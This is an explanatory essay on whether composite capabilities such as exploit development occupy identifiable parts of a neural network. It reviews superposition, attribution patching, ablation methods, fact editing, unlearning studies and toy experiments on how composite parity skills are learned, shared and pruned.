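# Locating composite capabilities in neural network parameters so that they can be removed

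## What it would mean for a capability to have a location in a network

A neural network is a program that computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers. The numbers that stay the same from one input to the next are its parameters, or weights. Training starts with random values for the parameters and gradually adjusts them until the network does well on its training data. A large language model has billions of parameters, and everything it can do, from translating a letter to repairing a program, depends on their values.

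Developers want some models to lack certain abilities. For example, a company might want a model that programs well but can't write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The usual remedy is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), such training doesn't remove capabilities entirely but makes their use selective. Removing the capability itself would be more thorough. It would also be fairly easy if the capability were located in an identifiable part of the network that did nothing else, because someone could switch that part off. It is an open question whether capabilities have locations in this sense.

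### The parts of a network

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons and attention heads. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. An attention head moves information between tokens. Some of its weights determine which tokens it copies from, and others determine what it copies.

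Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at a transformer. The total begins as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token at the input. Each head and each MLP then computes something from the current total and adds its result:

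stream after layer *n* = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the neurons have to share them. A small model's stream has hundreds of dimensions and a large model's can have tens of thousands, but every layer has its own MLP, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

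A network's parameters stay the same after training, while its activations, the values that the neurons, heads and residual stream take on, change with the input. A list of activations is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. In word embeddings, for instance, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction. The field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a network may also represent a concept elsewhere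 even when one direction has been found to control it, which matters for removal.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. A component here is any part that can be switched off separately, whether a weight, neuron, head, learned feature, connection or whole module.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a circuit small enough to describe in full, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The circuit performs one of their test tasks, which is to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative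 for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the position where the text has to end, which determines the prediction.

Researchers tested such circuits by ablation, which means setting a component to zero or a neutral value to see what the network loses. The network still did the task when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the few nodes inside it. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, which is about the strongest sense in which a capability can have a location.

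Even this circuit is not isolated from the rest of the network. Its two neurons and the two channels of its attention head have 41 connections to other parts, and closing quotes uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. These networks were also unusually tidy. In a normal, dense model that predicted text equally well, the circuits for the same sort of task were roughly 16 times larger. The task also involves producing only one token, while a program of any substantial length takes hundreds. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a specific token, and that behavior which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

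### Superposition

In large language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Switching that neuron off to damage the model's Korean could also damage its citations.

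The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colors. A network with two dimensions can store red, green and blue along directions 120 degrees apart, and recover the amount of each by measuring how far the stored point lies along that color's direction. If only red is present, the reading is 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. Those false readings are called interference, and a neuron that replaces negative values with zero removes them. The scheme fails when too many colors are present at once. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, and a certain dark red is stored at the same point as a salmon pink mixed from all three.

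Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them despite the interference. Language seems well suited to superposition, since most topics are absent from most sentences. There is also far more room than the color example suggests, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

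The colors also show how superposition affects removal. Suppose we delete red by flattening the plane along red's direction. Green on its own survives at three quarters of its former strength, but an equal mixture of green and blue vanishes because it lay on red's line, directly opposite red.

The two-dimensional case exaggerates the damage. With far more features than dimensions, the largest overlap between two directions can be no smaller than about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For *d* = 4,096 that is 1/64. At that overlap, flattening one direction removes about 1/4,096 of another feature's strength, which is negligible. Flattening 400 directions removes about a tenth, if the features are evenly spread. So on this picture the damage depends heavily on how many directions a capability uses.

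It is less settled how far this picture holds for large models. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Bricken and colleagues used one to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which were generally easier to interpret than the neurons. *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts studies of this kind as direct evidence of superposition. Sharkey and colleagues more cautiously leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. Their caution seems right, because the experimenter chooses the size of the set (Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072), so a large number of features isn't by itself evidence of superposition.

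A neuron can also do several jobs for reasons other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron turns on for only one kind of input, and about 0.7 if it turns on for two. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the mixed neuron even without superposition. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that larger units, such as attention heads, are polysemantic too, and that some representations may span several layers.

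### Composite capabilities, and what removing one involves

A composite capability is an ability that works by combining several more general skills. Exploit development is a good example because its parts are easy to name:

- reading code, to work out what a program does
- reasoning about program state, meaning what a program holds in memory at each point as it runs
- debugging, to find out why something behaved unexpectedly
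- planning a long task and changing the plan when a step fails
- specialist security knowledge about kinds of flaws and the protections against them

Every programmer needs the first four, and people who defend software need the last. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to develop exploits. The ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

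Researchers usually specify a removal with two datasets, a forget set that represents the capability to remove and a retain set that represents the abilities to keep. For exploit development, the forget set might contain worked exploits, and the retain set might contain ordinary programming, including bug fixes. The choice of examples matters a lot because the retain set directly protects only what it contains.

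Post-hoc unlearning removes a capability from a trained model, for example through further training that worsens its performance on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. Data filtering leaves the relevant data out of training, so that the model never learns the capability from them. Filtering is difficult for composite capabilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes complex behaviors that arise when knowledge combines with other abilities and that don't trace back to specific training examples. A developer can filter out texts about exploits, but not all the code, and the model may learn most of what it needs to write exploits from that code.

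*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that removal is complete when restoring the capability is about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. This standard is demanding, and a model can fail every test on the forget set and still fall far short of it.

It also matters whether the target is a fact or a skill. The question of which city is Canada's capital has one right answer, but programming in Perl, a scripting language, has no single answer to delete. The skill shows up in an unlimited range of programs, most of which nobody has written before, and testing it means running them.

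Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove both geography facts and the ability to program in Perl, and ran into different trouble with each. Their deepest edits against geography facts lowered accuracy at ranking the true completion to between 47% and 60%, but yes-or-no questions about each candidate still identified the true answer every time. The edits had made the facts harder to produce but not to recognize, and they also did too much damage elsewhere. When they edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to remove Perl, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly and then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps.

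The damage to languages related to Perl is more informative. In three of five further runs, the model's ability in Bash, another scripting language, fell too far before its ability in Perl had fallen far enough. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the retain set, and the same happened in all five new runs. These results come from one model and one family of methods, and the two batches of runs weren't a controlled comparison. Still, they are what one would expect under entanglement, where the capability to remove and the abilities to keep share components.

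### Three possible arrangements

What removal can achieve depends on how a capability relates to the general skills it draws on. There are three broad possibilities, and a real model could show a mix of them.

The capability could be *separate*, with components of its own. The model would then have a second copy of the code-reading and planning skills that exploit development requires. Ablating those components would remove exploit development and leave ordinary programming intact. But exploit development has much in common with everyday programming, and duplicating the shared skills would be wasteful in a network with little spare capacity, which is a reason to doubt that the capability is separate.

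The capability could be *partly shared*, with a small private part on top of general skills. The private part might hold specialist security knowledge, or the connections that combine the general skills on this kind of problem. Ablating it would stop exploit development with little effect on anything else. But if the private part is mostly knowledge, a reference text in the prompt might replace it, or a little further training might restore it, because the network would still have the more demanding skills. The removal could look perfect on the forget set and still fall well short of the standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

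Exploit development could also be *wholly shared*, meaning that it is just what the general skills do when they work together on a certain kind of problem. Then there is no set of components whose ablation would remove exploit development and spare the rest, and any edit that weakened it would also weaken code reading or planning. An edit that appeared to remove only exploit development would probably have changed when the model uses its skills and left the skills themselves in place. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, syntax and reasoning pathways, so unconstrained updates spread through shared weights and degrade legitimate scientific ability. The degree of sharing surely differs from one capability to another, though.

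The report on Claude Mythos Preview shows that the same general improvements made the model better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. This doesn't quite settle whether the two abilities share all their parameters, because the result would be explained equally well if exploit development used a small set of its own in addition to the shared ones.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes two possible sources of a model's generality. A model might be general because it contains a large, diverse collection of task-specific circuits, and then it should be possible in principle to remove some and keep others. Or it might use a single unified algorithm, and then there would be much less to separate. The paper leaves the question open. Two models could write the same programs and fix the same bugs but differ in this respect, so telling the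 two arrangements apart requires intervening inside the network.

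## How the location of a skill is measured

In a small network, a researcher could find the components behind a skill by switching off each one in turn. A large model has millions of neurons, so most studies score all of them with a quick estimate, then test only the highest-scoring ones by switching them off.

### From paired prompts to a ranked list

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical procedure to compare 46 tasks. The procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so their activations line up token by token. The researchers keep only pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly, since otherwise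 there may be no skill to locate.

Locating a skill also requires a measure of how well the model performs it. A common choice, *M*, is the score the model gives the right next token minus the score it gives the wrong one.

The exact way to test a neuron is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces that neuron's activation with its value from the second prompt, and lets the later layers recompute:

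effect = *M* on the original prompt − *M* with the neuron's value swapped

This takes a separate run for every neuron and every pair, and Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models in the study, has about 1.8 million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which is how fast *M* changes as each activation changes, and then:

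attribution score = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient of *M*

A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer depends on it.

Michaud and colleagues score groups of parameters instead, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron. They use the loss, which measures the model's prediction error:

ablation score = | average loss with the group − average loss without it |

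estimated score = | gradient of the loss · (parameters after ablation − parameters before) |

The dot means multiplying each parameter's gradient by its change and adding up the results. This score doesn't need pairs, so it works on any text, including whole programs. But it picks up every skill the text requires, so on a collection of worked exploits it would also highlight the components that handle ordinary code.

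Paired prompts have the opposite bias. Suppose one prompt contains a program with a flaw and the other contains the same program with the flaw fixed. Components that process both programs the same way score near zero, even if the model couldn't handle either program without them. So the choice of method can make a skill look more or less separate than it is.

### A worked example

Here is an invented network with four neurons, A to D. *M* is 4.0 on "The keys on the table" (so the network answers "are") and −1.7 on "The key on the table". *M* is the sum of the neurons' contributions and a constant. A, B and C contribute in proportion to their activations, while D contributes half the square of its activation. The last three columns give the actual drop in *M* after replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt (counterfactual ablation), its average over the two prompts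 (mean ablation), or zero.

| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Attribution score | Drop, counterfactual | Drop, mean | Drop, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A and D rank highest because they respond strongly to the difference between the prompts and also affect the answer a lot. B responds strongly to the difference but hardly affects the answer, while C affects the answer a lot but barely responds to the difference.

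The scores wrongly rank D above A. Attribution patching assumes that *M* keeps changing at its initial rate, but D's influence weakens as its activation falls. Errors like this are common in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (*R*² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how later layers respond to the change. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect and 27th by estimated effect.

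The remedy is to include the curvature, meaning how the gradient changes. For D the correction is ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, which brings the estimate down from 4 to the true value of 2. This takes extra computation, so the method first flags the components where curvature is large relative to the estimate. In one test on GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation.

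Averaging estimates over more prompts doesn't reliably remove their error, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured some effects exactly on a few prompts and used the errors they found to correct the estimates on other prompts. This cut the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

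Even perfect scores for single neurons wouldn't show the effect of removing a thousand at once, so researchers still need to ablate them together. Han and colleagues ablate the top 0.1% of neurons for a task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, all at once and measure accuracy on every other task, related or not.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

In the invented network, C looks unimportant under counterfactual ablation and almost as important as A under zero ablation. C is about equally active on both prompts, so it carries little information about whether the subject is plural. But the rest of the network works properly only when C has roughly its usual value.

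*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) warns against zero ablation because activations are seldom zero. Zeroing them can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the task. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing those values imprecisely can be disastrous for the model. Mean ablation is less disruptive but can also produce unnatural states. Counterfactual ablation largely avoids the problem by using values from a real prompt.

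The choice of ablation method makes a big difference. Han and colleagues tried all three methods on the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. They ablated the top neurons for one formal reasoning task (arithmetic, logic or code) and tested the model on the others. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points with counterfactual ablation, 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. They explain the largest drop by saying that counterfactual values actively push the model toward the wrong answer. On language tasks, however, zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation.

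A developer who deletes neurons can only set them to a constant, because there is no second prompt to take values from. The 6 to 8 points are therefore a better guide than the 33 to what deletion would achieve.

### Necessary and sufficient components

Ablating the quote-closing circuit destroyed the skill, so the circuit was necessary, and ablating everything else did not, so it was also sufficient. The same two tests work on the invented network. Counterfactual ablation of A and D takes *M* from 4.0 to −1.0, and the network wrongly answers "is". Ablating B and C instead leaves *M* at 3.3. Hanna and colleagues express sufficiency as faithfulness:

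*F* = (*m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>∅</sub>) / (*m* − *m*<sub>∅</sub>)

Let *m* be the performance of the whole model, *m*<sub>C</sub> its performance when only the circuit keeps its original values, and *m*<sub>∅</sub> its performance when nothing does. For A and D, the ratio (*m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>∅</sub>) / (*m* − *m*<sub>∅</sub>) is (3.3 + 1.7) / (4.0 + 1.7), or about 0.88. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85, so A and D would qualify. But if B and C were set to zero, *M* would drop to −0.3, and A and D would no longer be sufficient.

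Finding a necessary set of components isn't enough to remove a skill thoroughly, because disabling one component can stop the skill while leaving most of the others behind it intact. Ablating components one at a time can also miss some that matter. If either of two components can do a job alone, ablating just one shows no effect, so both look irrelevant.

Any large ablation also does some general damage. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.05% of a task's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on tasks from other domains fell by about 1 point. When they ablated the top 5%, it fell by about 17 points. Those neurons might contribute to the other tasks, or ablating that many neurons might harm the model whichever ones are chosen. To find out, researchers can ablate the same number of random components, preferably from the same layers and with similar activations. Without that baseline, a drop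 in performance is weak evidence about the role of the particular components.

### Overlap and double dissociation

A simple way to compare two skills is to ask how many of their top components they share. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two skills have 1,000 top neurons each and share 100, their Jaccard index is 100/1,900, or about 5%. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 from a million neurons would share only one on average. The index also depends on the sizes of the sets. Two random sets that each contain 5% of all neurons have an index of about 2.6%, and a set of 100 that lies entirely inside a set of 1,000 has an index of only 10%.

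Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for two almost identical skills, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. The index averaged 0.43, compared with a median of 0.11 across pairs of tasks. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, so beating a baseline of randomly chosen connections shows little.

The index also gives a barely relevant connection the same weight as a crucial one. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks. Pairs of circuits for tasks about linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, shared only slightly more connections than other pairs did. But these circuits performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks that required reasoning or factual knowledge.

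Brain injuries provide another kind of evidence. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. This is a double dissociation because each injury harms one ability and spares the other. It is more convincing than finding only one such injury, because the ability it harms may just be the more fragile of the two.

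Han and colleagues illustrate the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Zeroing the top 5% of neurons for language left the model's physics right but its grammar faulty, and zeroing the top 5% for physical reasoning had the opposite effect. This is only one question, and even a solid double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities occupy separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature showing that double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks.

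A composite capability is harder to locate because it depends on the skills it should be separated from. If exploit development relies on code reading, ablating the components for code reading should harm both. The most one can expect is a one-way result, in which ablating the components for exploit development makes it fail but leaves code reading intact. General damage can produce the same result, since the harder task will usually fail first. The main way to tell these explanations apart is to compare the targeted ablation with random ablations that harm exploit development equally. If the targeted components are specific to exploit development, the random ablations should do clearly more harm to ordinary programming.

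### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that where a fact shows up in a network is usually a poor guide to where to change it.

One way to locate a fact in a network is causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores some of the original activations. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces that to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighboring MLP layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If restoring those layers brings back much of it, they presumably carry the fact.

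Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then edited each fact at a range of layers using ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

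Part of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But the experiments also covered other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Across those conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

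An edit in one layer may override what other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact is gone. To address this, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later ones that extract an answer from it. It hypothesizes that edits should target the lookup, because if the fact remains in the stream, the model might still retrieve it another way.

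Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's data could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were highly imprecise in which weights they changed. When given the true location, even a simple method erased the details well and made them hard to recover.

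Knowing the correct location of a fact can be very useful for erasing it. However, these facts had a known location only because the training imposed one, and facts a model learns in ordinary training may be more spread out.

Hase and colleagues caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently from their short factual prompts. Overriding also applies less directly to skills, which have no single answer to replace. But the gap between locating something and being able to change it probably exists for skills too. A high attribution score makes a component a reasonable candidate for removal, but the only way to know whether removing it works is to remove it and compare the result with that of removing low-scoring components.

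## How composite skills are learned and stored in small networks

Exploit development has no agreed list of parts, so it is hard to tell whether an experiment has separated it from the skills it draws on. Michaud and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, whose parts they chose themselves, so they knew exactly what the composite skill required. The networks that learn the task are tiny, with one or two layers of neurons.

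### A task with known parts

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input in the task has control bits and random task bits. Each control bit stands for one atomic subtask, which has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and these sets do not overlap.

When one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of the task bits at the positions assigned to that control bit. When several are on, the subtask is composite, and the right answer is the parity of the task bits at all their positions together. The network is trained only on inputs and right answers, so it has to learn which positions go with which control bit.

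Here is a small example with three atomic subtasks, A, B and C:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask | A | B | C | A | B | C | C | A | B |
| Task bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only A's control bit is on, positions 1, 4 and 8 count. They hold three ones, so the answer is 1. If only B's control bit is on, positions 2, 5 and 9 count. They hold a single one, so the answer is 1. If both are on, all six positions count. They hold four ones, so the answer is 0.

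A quicker way to get the composite answer is to take the parity of the two atomic answers. Those are 1 and 1, so the composite answer is 0. This always works, so a network that can already do A and B only has to combine two bits.

### Why the parts make the whole learnable

The main learning experiment used four atomic subtasks with four positions each, spread over 64 task bits, so the composite subtask was the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random seed, on an equal mixture of the four atomic subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. A shortage of composite samples can't explain this failure, because only a fifth of the mixed data was composite.

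The better explanation is that knowing only some of the positions in a parity doesn't help predict the answer. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 can still only guess, because the last bit is as likely as not to flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that training gradually strengthens the right solution long before the error falls, so networks don't search through these choices blindly. But they also found that the number of training steps grows roughly as *n*<sup>O(*k*)</sup> for *k* positions among *n* bits, which makes 16 positions much harder to find than four. Atomic samples let the network find four sets of four positions separately and then combine the four resulting bits.

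Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse, as this would predict. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite, and those that did took much longer. Widening the single layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help (16 of 40 learned it). Still, the single-layer networks did better than networks trained on the composite alone, so the atomic samples must also help in some other way.

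*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) proves a similar result for transformers. The task is to follow a chain of *k* lookups, each of which combines information in the prompt with information the model has to learn. A broad class of learning methods, which serves as a standard model of gradient descent, needs data or computation exponential in *k* when it trains only on full chains. If the data also includes shorter chains, a transformer can learn the task with a polynomial number of samples, whether or not the shorter chains come first.

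This curriculum effect is awkward for a developer who wants a model without the composite skill, because the examples that make the skill learnable teach its parts, which the model is supposed to keep.

A network doesn't always build a composite skill from its parts. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained small networks on pairs of functions in which a "child" function combines its parent's output with a new parity. When the children were about as common in the data as their parents, the networks learned none of 96 children before its parent. When the children were five times as common, the networks learned 73 of 96 first. A network that learns the child first can't have built it from a finished version of the parent. So the training data can affect whether a composite skill reuses its parts, although the order of learning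 doesn't show which neurons the network uses in the end.

### Entanglement between unrelated skills

To study how skills are stored, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two "skill trees". One consisted of the atomic subtasks A, B and C and their composite ABC, and the other of D, E, F and their composite DEF. They aimed to keep ABC and remove DEF by pruning, or permanently deleting, neurons, starting with those that had the lowest ablation scores on ABC.

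Accuracy on ABC fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training often restored it. That is too little training to learn ABC from scratch, which means much of the mechanism must have survived. They then pruned as far as they could while still being able to bring ABC back to 98% accuracy. In many networks they could also recover some of DEF, but in others they could recover none of it. How entangled ABC and DEF were depended heavily on the random seed.

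Sharing neurons between ABC and DEF should have little benefit. They use different task bits, so intermediate results from one don't help compute the other, and they could share at most the final step of combining three bits. Yet some neurons mattered a lot to subtasks in both trees. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this overlap, because it rewards correct answers regardless of where the network computes them.

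Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found much the same with an even simpler function. Its first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and its last two outputs only on the last two inputs. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the paths between related ones. With two or three hidden layers, the difference was no longer significant. Repeatedly deleting the weakest connections and retraining did separate the two halves.

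The type of neuron also affects how easily functions can be separated. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) compares networks on two functions that share one input variable. In a network of ordinary neurons, pruning the neurons most important to one function damaged the other in proportion. In a bilinear network, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums together, pruning separated the functions much more cleanly.

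Pruning neurons can also make skills look more entangled than they are. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on several tasks and tried to separate two of them: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, the score for double dissociation was 0.00 when they ablated neurons, 0.37 when they ablated sets of perpendicular directions, and 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be perpendicular. So two skills can use the same neurons and still be separable. This method might also separate ABC from DEF. It may not separate ABC from A, because the overlap there may be part of how the network computes the answer.

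### Group lasso

Training can also push a skill into fewer neurons before pruning begins. Michaud and colleagues did this with a group lasso penalty, which they added to the loss:

*R*(θ) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> √( Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> θ<sub>*i*</sub>² )

training objective = loss on ABC + λ*R*(θ)

Each group *g* contains one neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias. The penalty is the sum of the lengths of the groups' parameter vectors, and λ sets its strength.

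Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the group lasso penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If they are (3, 4) and (0, 0), it is 5 + 0 = 5. The more common penalty on the sum of squares is 25 in both cases, so only training with the group lasso favors the arrangement that leaves a neuron empty. The group lasso also pushes a neuron's weights toward zero just as strongly when they are already small, so the weights of neurons that aren't needed for the task go all the way to zero. As *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains, either all the weights in a group become zero or none do.

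After 10,000 steps of this training on ABC, with λ = 0.001, more neurons could be pruned before the network lost ABC. DEF didn't come back at any level of pruning.

The penalty concentrated ABC and erased DEF, along with anything else that ABC didn't need, rather than moving the two skills to different places. That is fine for making a specialist network, which only has to keep a few abilities. But removing one unwanted skill from a general model this way would mean specifying nearly everything else the model does as abilities to keep. Even for specialist models the advantage is uncertain, since in the same paper's experiment on Python text, pruning and retraining seemed more efficient without the penalty.

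ABC and DEF are also an easy case because they have no component skills in common. Removing DEF while keeping ABC is like removing exploit development while keeping translation. Removing ABC while keeping A, B and C would be closer to removing exploit development while keeping ordinary programming, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test this.

### What sharing costs

The damage that removing a skill does to other skills depends on how many components they share. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose exploit development uses 100 components and ordinary programming uses 200. Some of the 100 are used only by exploit development, and programming needs the rest too. Exploit development fails once it loses any 40 of its components, while programming gets worse in proportion to the number it loses. The last three columns give the share of programming's components that each approach destroys.

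| Shared | Private | Remove 40, private ones first | Remove 40 at random | Remove all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 70 | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| 60 | 40 | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| 80 | 20 | 10% | 16% | 40% |
| 100 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% |

When 60 components are shared, a developer who knows which components are private to exploit development can disable that skill without losing any programming ability, while one who can't tell them apart loses 12% of it. Knowing the location helps most in this case and doesn't help when the skill is entirely private or entirely shared.

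But the removal that leaves programming intact also leaves 60 of the 100 components in place, and someone might rebuild the skill from them. Removing those too would eliminate 30% of programming. So when sharing is moderate, the skill can't be removed thoroughly without damaging programming.

Real skills won't follow these proportions, partly because it matters how the parts combine. Accuracy on a parity task drops to chance when any one part is missing. In a network with 32 tasks, Minniti and colleagues used a combination that allows partial performance with one part missing. The answer is 0 only if a private part and a shared part are both 1. The error on one such task starts at about 0.81 bits when the network has learned neither part, and in theory should fall to 0.5 bits with one part and 0 with both. The network learned the private part early, and its error stayed near 0.5 bits for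 thousands of steps until it learned the shared one. Removing one part of a skill like this would leave some of the ability intact.

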